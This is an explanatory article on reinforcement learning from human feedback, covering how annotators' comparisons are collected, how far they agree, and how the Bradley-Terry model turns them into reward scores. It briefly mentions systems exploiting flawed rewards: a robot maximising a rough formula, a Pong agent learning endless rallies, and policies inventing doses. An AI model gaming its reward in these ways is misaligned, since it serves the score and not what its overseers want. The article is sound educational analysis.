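# Reinforcement learning from human feedback and what it assumes about human preferences

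## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works and where it came from

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices by giving each output a score, and the first model then trains to produce outputs that score highly. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the method up to video games and simulated robots. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic applied it to large language models, where it became a standard way to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

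### Goals that are easy to recognise and hard to write down

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks people want a machine to do have no score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to do that for a well-scrambled egg. A robot trained on a rough formula often maximises the formula without doing what anyone wanted.

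RLHF relies on people's ability to recognise a goal even when they can't specify it. They may not be able to demonstrate the task for a machine to copy either, for instance when the robot has many joints and a body nothing like a human one. But they can still watch two short clips and tell which looks more like a backflip.

The gap between what a model is trained to do and what people want is less visible with language. Developers commonly trained a language model to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing, then adapted it to a task by having it imitate human-written examples. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) objected that this kind of imitation treats inventing a fact the same as choosing a different synonym, because both depart from the example. The model also learns to copy bad examples along with good ones. Automatic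 measures didn't solve the problem. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, counts overlapping words between a summary and a human-written reference, and critics had already found that it tracked human judgment poorly.

### The vocabulary and the three steps

For a language model, the prompt is the text a user supplies and the response is the text the model produces. The policy is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability, which training changes. Before RLHF begins, developers usually put the policy through supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good responses to sample prompts and the model trains to imitate them. Stiennon and colleagues used the resulting model to write many of the first summaries for comparison and as the starting point for both models described below.

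After that come three steps.

1. **Collect comparisons.** What goes in is a set of prompts with two or more responses to each. Annotators, the people who judge the outputs, choose the response they think better. What comes out is a file of pairwise preferences, each recording a prompt, two responses and the winner.
2. **Fit a reward model.** The pairwise preferences go in. The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped, so that it outputs a single number, the scalar reward, where it used to output text. It trains until winning responses tend to score above losing ones, under an assumption about scores and choices known as the Bradley-Terry model. The result can score any response to any prompt, including responses no person has ever read.
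3. **Train the policy.** The inputs are the starting policy, the reward model and a fresh set of prompts with no human labels. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, while a KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from its starting distribution. Out comes a changed policy, whose responses can go back to the annotators for another round.

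Researchers use a reward model because reinforcement learning can require hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to grade in full. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a learned reward model cut the required human interaction by roughly three orders of magnitude, and their annotators judged less than 1% of what the program did. The drawback is that the policy learns from the model's predictions of what people would choose rather than directly from their judgments.

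Collecting human comparisons throughout training matters. When Christiano and colleagues gathered them all at the start in one test, the reward model captured only part of the goal. A program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to rallies that went on indefinitely.

### From simulated robots to chat assistants

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues cited years of earlier work on learning from comparisons, much of it on small problems or with features that researchers had coded by hand. Their contribution was to apply the method at a larger scale. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description, then compared pairs of clips lasting a second or two, taking three to five seconds on average to answer. The program received no other information about its goal. On eight simulated robot tasks, a program trained on 700 comparisons nearly matched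 one trained on the true reward.

Results on Atari games were weaker, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. Human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning in the racing game Enduro, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. But in Qbert the program never got past the first level. The best-known result was a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. Backflips had no existing reward function. The researchers made those comparisons themselves, so the result is good evidence that a person can teach a program a goal they have clearly in mind, but weaker evidence about feedback from a crowd.

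Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries written by their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) to the original posters' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. The feedback-trained models wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation at the 6.7-billion-parameter size. The models also produced news summaries nearly as good as the human-written references without any training on news, which suggests that they had learned more than preferences specific to Reddit.

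In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from a single task, summarising, to almost any request OpenAI's customers typed. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for some of a set of roughly 13,000 prompts and ranked responses to prompts from a set of 33,000. Another 31,000 prompts, with no human labels, were used for reinforcement learning. (OpenAI's own diagram also has three steps, but it counts supervised fine-tuning as the first and combines collecting comparisons with fitting the reward model.) Nearly half the requests were for open-ended writing, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering, which automatic metrics handle well.

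The main result for the new models, which OpenAI called InstructGPT, was that annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version to GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. That comparison slightly overstates the method's benefit, because GPT-3 had no training in following instructions. In a stricter test, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had only the supervised fine-tuning. That margin comes from the training OpenAI did after the supervised stage. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and they did not claim to have captured human values in general.

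A month later, Anthropic described its own assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The work mainly used a 52-billion-parameter model and aimed to make it both helpful and harmless, two goals that often conflict. Crowdworkers chatted with the model, saw two candidate responses at each turn and chose the more helpful. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The first batch of data held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harm. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, since a refusal can be ideal for avoiding harm but useless as help. Reward models trained on a mixture learned to handle both. In a last phase of about five weeks, Anthropic updated its models roughly weekly and had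 crowdworkers chat with the new versions, which improved both the data and the assistant.

### Why one recipe fits such different tasks

Annotators judged different material in each project: film clips, then summaries, then lists of four to nine responses, then turns in a conversation. The later steps don't depend on the type of material, because the reward model trains on pairs of outputs with the preferred one marked, and the reinforcement learning algorithm uses a numerical score. To apply the method in a new field, a developer mostly needs people who can compare two outputs and choose one.

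Bai and colleagues looked for tasks where people's intuitions are complex and "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize", because they expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage there. They chose conversation partly because almost any text-based task can be done through it. They mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

Some parts of the method changed when it moved from simulated robots to language models. For the robots, a clip's score was the sum of the rewards at each moment, so the reward model had to learn how much each moment contributed. Stiennon and colleagues gave each summary a single reward. A simulated robot also begins by flailing, whereas a pretrained language model can already write a decent paragraph, and much of what feedback does is make its better outputs more frequent. That probably helps explain why tens of thousands of comparisons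 had such a large effect.

The method can be used for different kinds of tasks because it doesn't depend on the content being compared. For the same reason, a pairwise preference has the same form whatever the annotator's reason for it. An annotator may have chosen a response because it was true, polite, or long, but the data records only that it was chosen. Anthropic instructed its crowdworkers to reward honesty, yet they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

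### Where the method stands in 2026

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes two others alongside RLHF. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as matching a known answer in mathematics or running a test that code has to pass. For rubric rewards, an AI judge (a language model doing the grading) applies a list of criteria to each response, and a formula combines the results into a scalar reward. All three types of reward are used in the same kind of reinforcement learning.

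Verifiable rewards suit tasks where somebody can write down what counts as correct, so the original problem doesn't arise. A developer still has to decide whether to reward anything besides correctness, such as style or length. Rubrics can also be used for open-ended tasks, but training then depends heavily on the quality of the judge. Using a model's judgments in place of people's is an old idea by the field's standards. *Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, kept human comparisons for helpfulness and used AI feedback for harmlessness.

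Outsiders can't tell how much each source contributes to a leading model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions paid workers who help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Its description of the training process adds only that post-training aims at the values in the company's constitution, a published document about how Claude should behave, and gives no proportions. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, had already listed training data and methods as undisclosed for the preceding models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5.

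OpenAI is no more forthcoming. The section on data and training in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning but does not mention human feedback. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, covers user conversations, synthetic data and material from vendors and experienced professionals, but does not list preferences or rewards separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* does include human-preference data in its list of post-training data. But Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of a project that scores developers on disclosure, gave Google a score of zero on whether it explains how it acquires its data.

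So at least some of the leading developers still have people compare outputs, and those choices still affect a model only through the three steps. Each step depends on assumptions. Recording a winner assumes that the annotator had a preference and that it was about the right thing. Giving each response one number works only if everything that made one response better fits on a single scale that holds for all annotators. The final round of training assumes that the number keeps its meaning for responses unlike any the annotators compared. What must human preferences be like for these assumptions to hold, and what is lost when they don't?

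## Collecting preferences from annotators

A patient who takes an ACE inhibitor, a common type of blood-pressure drug, asks a chat assistant whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. The developer shows two answers to a clinician, who is an expert annotator because she has professional knowledge of the task. Answer A is warm and long but omits the risk to the kidneys from taking the two drugs together, while Answer B is curt but gives the warning. She picks B and writes in the comment box that the patient needs to know about the kidney risk, and that she liked A's tone.

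This case is made up, but the steps around it are typical. The only part of her judgment that reaches the reward model is that she preferred B to A.

### Where the prompts and responses come from

The ranking data for InstructGPT contained about 33,200 prompts. OpenAI's customers wrote about 26,600 of them while trying out earlier versions of the model on a web page, and annotators wrote the rest. Ouyang and colleagues capped each customer at 200 prompts and filtered out personal information. Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own questions and judged the model's answers.

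This difference affects what a preference is about. OpenAI's annotators had to infer what a stranger wanted, and OpenAI told them to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. The clinician has the same problem, because she can't ask the patient about existing kidney disease or how many tablets they plan to take.

The responses should come from the model in training, or a closely related one, because the reward model will have to score that model's output. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, calls such data "on-policy". Models write differently, and a reward model trained on one model's responses may misjudge another's. Lambert concedes that there is little public documentation of this, though several developers have reported gains from repeated rounds of collection.

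Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that their reward model became less accurate when both responses scored highly, partly because the data contained few pairs that good. Anthropic's weekly model updates added more pairs at the top of the quality range. The reward model also failed badly on an example written by people. It scored a fluent but subtly wrong answer to a question about US presidential elections much higher than one that admitted ignorance, perhaps because it had trained only on text written by models.

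In the ibuprofen case, suppose the policy now always mentions the kidneys but has started to invent safe doses. More pairs like A and B would train the reward model to penalize an omission the policy no longer makes, without teaching it to penalize invented doses.

Because responses go stale, developers buy comparisons in batches. Lambert says a typical contract with a data vendor runs about six weeks, with weekly deliveries, and a smaller one costs roughly $500,000. Buyer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The early batches are partly for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of the data in them. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. If it isn't, the buyer may have to keep collecting comparisons between responses from a model it has little confidence in. Vendors also have limited staff, so buyers have to book mathematics or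 coding work weeks ahead.

### Who the annotators are and what they are told

OpenAI and Anthropic picked their annotators quite differently. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues tested how often applicants agreed with the researchers on which text was sensitive and how to rank responses, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Applicants also wrote answers to delicate prompts and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. Of the 19 selected annotators who answered a survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American.

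Bai and colleagues spot-checked the writing of their most prolific workers instead of filtering on agreement. They guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well. Roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data at that point.

The instructions matter at least as much as the people. In the guide for its final evaluations, OpenAI asked for outputs that were helpful, truthful and harmless, and explained how to trade these off. Truth and harmlessness usually took priority over helpfulness. Annotators could still prefer a much more helpful answer if it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, except in a "high stakes domain" such as medical advice. A clinician following that guide would choose B without much hesitation.

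But Ouyang and colleagues used that guide to evaluate the finished models. When collecting training data, they had annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Under that rule, an annotator could argue for A as the fuller and friendlier reply. So the same person, with the same values and medical knowledge, could record the opposite preference because the developer had given them different instructions.

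Anthropic relied more on its crowdworkers' intuition, but warned them to distrust web links and statistics. It told them to press a button near the middle of the scale if two responses seemed equally good or bad.

### What gets clicked and what gets kept

OpenAI's annotators rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. They then ranked all the responses to the prompt on a screen where they were encouraged to mark ties between responses of similar quality. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings, excluding ties.

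Anthropic's interface had a row of eight buttons, running from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no button for an exact tie. The instructions told people who saw no difference to use the middle buttons, which marked the weakest grade of preference. Bai and colleagues then excluded every comparison with that grade and treated all the others as wins of equal weight. The remaining data recorded only which response won, and left out judgments that two responses were about equally good.

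A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Eight buttons can carry up to three bits, and a bare winner can carry at most one. It carries less if the winner was predictable. If a fraction *p* of clinicians would choose B, the average information in one clinician's choice is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 when *p* is one half and about 0.47 when *p* is 0.9. The clinician's record is probably nearer the lower figure, since most of her colleagues would presumably also want the warning.

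The record doesn't show how much better B was, that the annotator chose it because of the kidney warning, or that A was better in one respect. From this pair alone, a reward model could equally well learn to favor the warning, brevity, or curtness. Only other pairs, in which those features don't all occur together, can correct a wrong lesson.

Newer projects also discard much of the data they collect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) collected 972 judgments from people comparing answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, on a five-point scale with a middle option and space for notes. Of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks, 148 were ties. The researchers then dropped every "slightly better" judgment because people were much less consistent about slight preferences. This left 291 clear preferences, less than a third of the original judgments, but it also removed the close calls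 where an expert's finer distinctions would show up.

Discarding ties gives annotators who rarely choose them more influence on the reward model than those who choose them often. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert aesthetic judgment, some annotators never used the tie option, while one used it for 25.7% of pairs. But annotators who chose ties more often also agreed less with the group's consensus, which, according to the paper, suggests that they were missing real differences in quality.

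Some datasets, such as NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), include annotators' written justifications for their preferences. According to a language model's classification, 90.1% of the justifications mentioned factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as correctness, and only 5.9% mentioned style. The paper attributes this to its guidance, which told annotators to focus on substance. That may be right, but annotators who know they should judge substance will also tend to write about substance, even if something else influenced their choice.

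Experimental evidence supports that worry. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI responses and then justify their choices. Four times per person, the justification page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

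The justification page didn't show the two responses side by side, so the task partly tested memory. The texts were also unfamiliar, and little was at stake. A clinician who chose B for its kidney warning would probably notice if the warning were missing. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a written rationale as an accurate record of how the person decided.

### How far annotators agree

Annotators who guessed between two responses would agree 50% of the time. The InstructGPT annotators, who had passed a screening test, agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group that Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening doesn't seem to have increased agreement. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. When Wu's participants judged pairs from the dataset Anthropic released, they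 matched the stored labels only 56.1% of the time.

It would be natural to expect more from experts. The evidence from medicine suggests that it depends on the question.

- **Is this answer correct?** Ten physicians graded language models' answers to clinical questions for *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026). Pairs of physicians agreed 84.1% of the time on average. On how difficult the questions were, they agreed only a little better than chance.
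- **Which answer is better?** *MedSonor* (2026), which introduces a medical model that works with clinical audio, had six physicians compare answers from different models. Pairs of them made the same choice 59.6% of the time. Ties counted as a third option, so guessing would do worse than 50% here. The physicians had only 18 comparisons in common, and the uncertainty runs from 46% to 74%. All six agreed on four of the 18.
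- **What should the doctor do?** In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 25 physicians chose a clinical action in 50 cases where values conflict. Depending on which two physicians you compare, they made the same choice in anywhere from 38% to 82% of cases.

Expertise seems to produce agreement mainly on questions with checkable answers. If a response mentions a kidney risk, nearly all clinicians will agree that it does. They are less likely to agree on which of two responses is better, because each has to decide how much a warm tone should count.

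People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. Ten of the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The sample is small, but these people were judging answers to their own questions, which ought to be the easiest to judge consistently.

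*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Annotators rated how harmful each prompt was from 0 to 100 rather than choosing between two responses, so the figure is not an error rate for pairwise preferences.

It also depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. For each annotator, they divided the spread of ratings within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the spread they would expect from a random selection of that person's ratings. Someone whose ratings vary as much within a theme as across all themes scores as inconsistent. That person may be careless, or may be distinguishing carefully between mild and serious prompts on the same theme.

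The analysis shows that the choice of annotators shifts the labels in a particular direction. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so if these differences are errors, they don't cancel out. In a simulation with panels of five, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would produce a better reward model.

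### Noise, ambiguity and real disagreement

Annotators' mistakes and real differences in their preferences can produce the same agreement rate. If everyone shares the same true preference on every pair, but each annotator independently records the wrong one with probability *e*, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate corresponds to an error rate of about 16%. The agreement rate would also be 73% if nobody made mistakes but about 16% of annotators sincerely preferred the other response on every pair.

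A developer should respond differently in the two cases, and there is a third possibility as well. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes label noise, which includes annotators' mistakes, from preference ambiguity, where several outputs may be valid under different user intentions. Splitting off real disagreement gives three ways in which a second clinician could come to record "A over B":

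| | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | She was tired and skimmed past the warning in B | Ask again, or ask more people |
| Ambiguity | She thought the task was to judge bedside manner | Clearer instructions, or more context about the patient |
| Real disagreement | She saw the warning, but thinks a curt answer will make patients stop asking | More labels won't settle it; someone has to decide whose view counts, or keep both |

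Repeated questions are the best test for noise. In PRISM, a dataset of human scores for AI responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person scored a reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. It is hard to believe these scores reflect a preference, and the researchers classified 57% of the 44 cases as this kind of noise. Another 32% looked more like ambiguity in one person's judgment. One annotator gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another, plausibly because it seemed balanced on one day and evasive on the other. The researchers relied on interpretation to classify the cases and included only those that were already inconsistent, so the percentages don't describe annotation in general.

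A trained reward model can also help identify suspect labels. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, examined one trained on Anthropic's released comparisons and found that it scored the rejected response higher in 26% of them. They then had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same pairs. It agreed with the human annotator on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the annotator both before and after this training, but on only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed both times. They conclude that ambiguous entries in the data are partly responsible. However, two language models can share a bias, so the human isn't necessarily wrong when both disagree with the label.

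Label noise may barely affect the usual quality measure, the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response. When Wu deliberately reversed 10% of the labels, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

Forced choices also hide cases where the annotator found both responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to accept or reject each of three responses separately, with three people judging every prompt. On 79% of 107 prompts, at least two of the responses were each accepted by a majority. Chua and colleagues give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

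The result is good evidence that people often find more than one answer acceptable. The study takes it as a sign that several cultural perspectives are valid at once, but the result doesn't by itself show that people divide along cultural lines. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw, and if each had accepted responses independently at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have shown the same pattern.

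With most RLHF data, developers can't separate any of this afterwards. To save money, OpenAI had most of its comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that checking for noise by repeating 5% of items would add only $250 to a $5,000 annotation job. But repeats don't catch an annotator who misunderstands the task in the same way every time. A clinician who mistakenly believes she is grading bedside manner will choose the same response both times, and the developer will discover the misunderstanding only by reading her notes.

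## Turning comparisons into a single score

When the clinician picks B over A, the reward model learns that B should score higher, but not by how much. To turn choices into scores, developers need a rule that links the two, usually the Bradley-Terry model.

### The formula and the loss

Give every response a positive number *u* for its strength, and suppose people choose between two responses in proportion to their strengths. The chance that response *i* beats response *j* is then

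P(i beats j) = uᵢ / (uᵢ + uⱼ)

A response three times as strong as its rival wins three times out of four. A neural network more naturally outputs numbers that can be negative, so write each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score *r*. Dividing top and bottom by the strength of *i* gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Only the difference between the two scores is left. When it is zero, each response wins half the time.

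Suppose a third answer to the ibuprofen question, C, just says that the drug is fine. If the scores are 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C, the formula predicts that B beats A 73% of the time, A beats C 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. The last figure follows from the other two because the odds multiply. The odds are about 2.7 to 1 that B beats A and the same that A beats C, so they are about 7.4 to 1 that B beats C.

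In training, the scores are the unknowns and the choices are given. For each recorded pair, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

loss = −log P(winner beats loser) = log(1 + e^(r_loser − r_winner))

If the model scores B above A by 1, the loss from the clinician's choice of B is 0.31. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 1.31 if A is ahead by 1. Training raises B's score relative to A's, with a gradient equal in size to the probability the model gave to the clinician choosing A. The gradient is therefore nearly three times as large when A was ahead by 1 (0.73) as when B was (0.27), even if the clinician chose B by mistake.

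If 73 out of 100 clinicians chose B, the loss would be lowest with B's score about 1 point higher. But developers usually ask only one person, and then the loss on that pair keeps falling as the scores move apart, so training on similar pairs has to limit the gap.

The network makes this possible by scoring similar texts similarly. In the conventional design, a language model processes the prompt and response as one piece of text. At the last token (a word or part of a word), it produces a hidden state, a list of typically several thousand numbers that depends on the whole text. A small final layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to give the score. The same network scores both responses in a pair. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a replacement for this design.

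Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) point out in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* that RLHF data has far fewer comparisons per item than the data used to rank competitors with the same formula. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, 130 models had been in an average of more than 26,000 comparisons each. A response in RLHF data is typically compared only once. That is too few to estimate a separate score for each response, so the reward model has to predict scores from features of the text. Sun and colleagues prove that a network can recover the true score differences given enough data, assuming, among other things, that true scores exist and vary smoothly with the features.

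### Why the zero point is arbitrary

Adding 10 to all three scores in the ibuprofen example leaves the predictions at 73%, 73% and 88%, because the tens cancel. Comparisons can therefore determine scores only up to an added constant. Since annotators nearly always compare two answers to the same prompt, that constant can be different for every prompt. If an answer about ibuprofen scores 12 and a limerick scores 3, the limerick may still be just as good a response to its own prompt.

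Adding the same constant to every reward mostly does no harm for a chatbot, because the policy only chooses between responses to the same prompt. But it can change the best plan in tasks with a variable number of steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a program that loses 1 point for each step until it reaches a goal, so its best plan is to get there quickly. If every step is worth 2 points more, the program gains 1 point per step, and its best plan is never to reach the goal. Yet comparisons between clips of equal length would look the same under both rewards.

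One remedy would be to have annotators compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues tried this and got better reward models, especially where the two answers to each prompt were similar. But their annotators were other reward models, which can score any answer and so can compare any two. The result doesn't show whether a clinician could judge an answer about ibuprofen against a limerick written for a different prompt.

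### Thurstone, Bradley and Terry, and von Neumann and Morgenstern

The idea of inferring a scale from comparisons goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 paper "A law of comparative judgment". In his model each item has a true value, but a person's impression of it varies around that value along a bell curve, and the person picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry's 1952 version in effect uses a slightly different curve, the logistic, which is easier to calculate with. The choice of curve hardly matters here. If Thurstone's model is scaled to give 73% for neighbouring answers, it gives 89% for B against C, compared with 88% in Bradley and Terry's.

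The source of the randomness matters more. Sun and colleagues describe one reading, in which the developer draws an annotator at random from a population and each annotator has fixed biases. On that reading, 73% means that 73% of people prefer B, while on Thurstone's it can mean that one person would pick B 73% of the time. The formula is the same for both, so a reward model can't distinguish disagreement among clinicians from inconsistency in one tired clinician's choices.

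The justification for treating preferences as numbers to be maximised comes from a separate tradition. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about one person choosing between gambles. They assumed that the person can compare any two gambles and has transitive preferences (someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z). They also assumed that neither small enough changes in the odds nor mixing the same third gamble into both options would flip a strict preference. Under these assumptions, the outcomes can be numbered so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average number.

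Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, writes that the theorem in theory gives designers license to build reward functions. That license is limited. The theorem applies only if preferences meet its conditions, and it doesn't show that anyone's do. It covers one person, so it gives no rule for combining the preferences of many annotators. It also doesn't specify how often people choose against their own preferences, so the Bradley-Terry curve is an extra assumption. Finally, the theorem derives its numbers from choices between gambles, whereas annotators compare finished responses.

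An example from Knox and colleagues shows why gambles matter. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a risky one gives either a prize or −10, with equal chances. Anyone comparing the outcomes will rank the prize first, 0 second and −10 last, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the risky action is worth taking only if the prize is more than 10, so even an error-free ranking of the outcomes can't determine which action is better.

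The Bradley-Terry model gets around the problem by estimating how much better one response is solely from how often people choose it over the other, without using anyone's stated strength of preference. The estimated gap is large if people nearly always choose the prize over the safe result, and small if their choices are closer to evenly split.

### What has to be true of people's choices

The formula describes annotators correctly only if they can compare any two responses and their preferences are transitive. A single score must capture everything that matters about a response, and the choice between two responses must not depend on which others are available. Annotators must also make more errors the closer two responses are in quality.

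It is hard to know how often comparability fails, because developers tend to discard the pairs that would show it. OpenAI dropped ties and Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences, while Knox and colleagues let people answer "can't tell" and then excluded those answers. The formula can represent a tie as two equal scores, but no pair of scores can represent "can't compare". Suppose the clinician can't decide how to weigh A's warmth against B's warning. If the two were tied, correcting a typo in A should make her prefer A. If she can't compare them, the correction won't settle the choice.

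Raheja and Pochhi's (2026) survey of training methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, lists transitivity among the assumptions that fail in practice, since people's preferences can form a circle when different qualities decide different comparisons. The formula requires more than transitivity. If clinicians chose B over A 73% of the time, A over C 73% of the time, and B over C 75% of the time, their preferences would be transitive, but no three scores could reproduce those figures, because under the formula the first two imply 88% for the third.

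The evidence against a single stable score is more direct. Wang and colleagues analysed HelpSteer2, in which several people rated the same response from 0 to 4. Helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of responses, and 24% of responses received both low and high ratings. In MultiPref, a dataset with several judgments of each pair, annotators preferred different responses in 46% of pairs. When raters disagree like this, a single score often averages the views of two opposing groups.

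Some disagreement between annotators presumably comes from mistakes or different readings of the scale, rather than differences of opinion. In HelpSteer2, ratings of correctness split almost exactly as often as ratings of helpfulness (24.2% against 24.3% with both low and high ratings). If only opinions divided annotators, correctness ratings should have split less often. Wang and colleagues conclude that disagreement is stronger on subjective qualities. Annotators did agree completely about harmlessness on 87% of MultiPref's examples, but many of those pairs may have contained nothing harmful to disagree about.

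The proposed replacement for the single score is a network that outputs a spread of possible scores for each response. It produced separate clusters of scores for 63% of the responses where human ratings were polarised, but also for 38% of those where ratings were within a point of each other. So the clusters are only a rough guide to where people disagree.

The assumption that other options don't matter comes from a general rule of choice that the psychologists R. Duncan Luce and Roger Shepard developed in the late 1950s. Under this rule, adding a third response leaves the odds between the first two unchanged. Suppose half of clinicians prefer A and half prefer B, and the developer adds a near-copy of B. The rule predicts that each response will get a third of the first choices. But A's supporters would probably stay with A, and the other half would split between B and the near-copy.

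That could affect data from annotators who rank several responses at once, as OpenAI's did. Plackett-Luce, which extends Bradley-Terry to full rankings, treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the best response, then of the best one left, and so on. For three responses with scores of 2, 1 and 0, it gives the order from highest score to lowest a probability of only 49%. Showing two responses at a time reduces the problem but may not remove it. Lambert mentions that preferences can shift as a person labels many examples in sequence. His publisher, Manning, lists the order and choice of options among the things that affect judgments in its summary of his chapter *The Nature of Preferences*.

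Errors do seem more likely when responses are close, since people who judged the same pairs twice repeated their "slightly better" choices less often than their "much better" ones. But those ratings measure how close the responses *seemed*. A fluent answer that gives a wrong dose may look slightly better than its rival but be far worse, and annotators will then choose it most of the time. The formula can't account for this. If annotators choose the worse answer 60% of the time, it treats their choices as evidence that the answer is better. For expert tasks, this is probably the most worrying of the five assumptions, since the most important differences often take expertise to see.

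### When the right order is enough

Sun and colleagues defend reward models without assuming that the formula is true. To pick the best of several responses, a developer needs only their order. A learned score has what they call *order consistency* if it ranks every pair as the true score would, and stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change that. If the formula gives B a 73% chance of being preferred to A and the real figure is 85%, B still ranks higher.

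If a score only needs to rank responses correctly, the Bradley-Terry loss is one of several ways to learn it. One alternative uses an ordinary classifier trained on single responses instead of pairs. The classifier predicts whether each response won its comparison, and its confidence in a win serves as the score.

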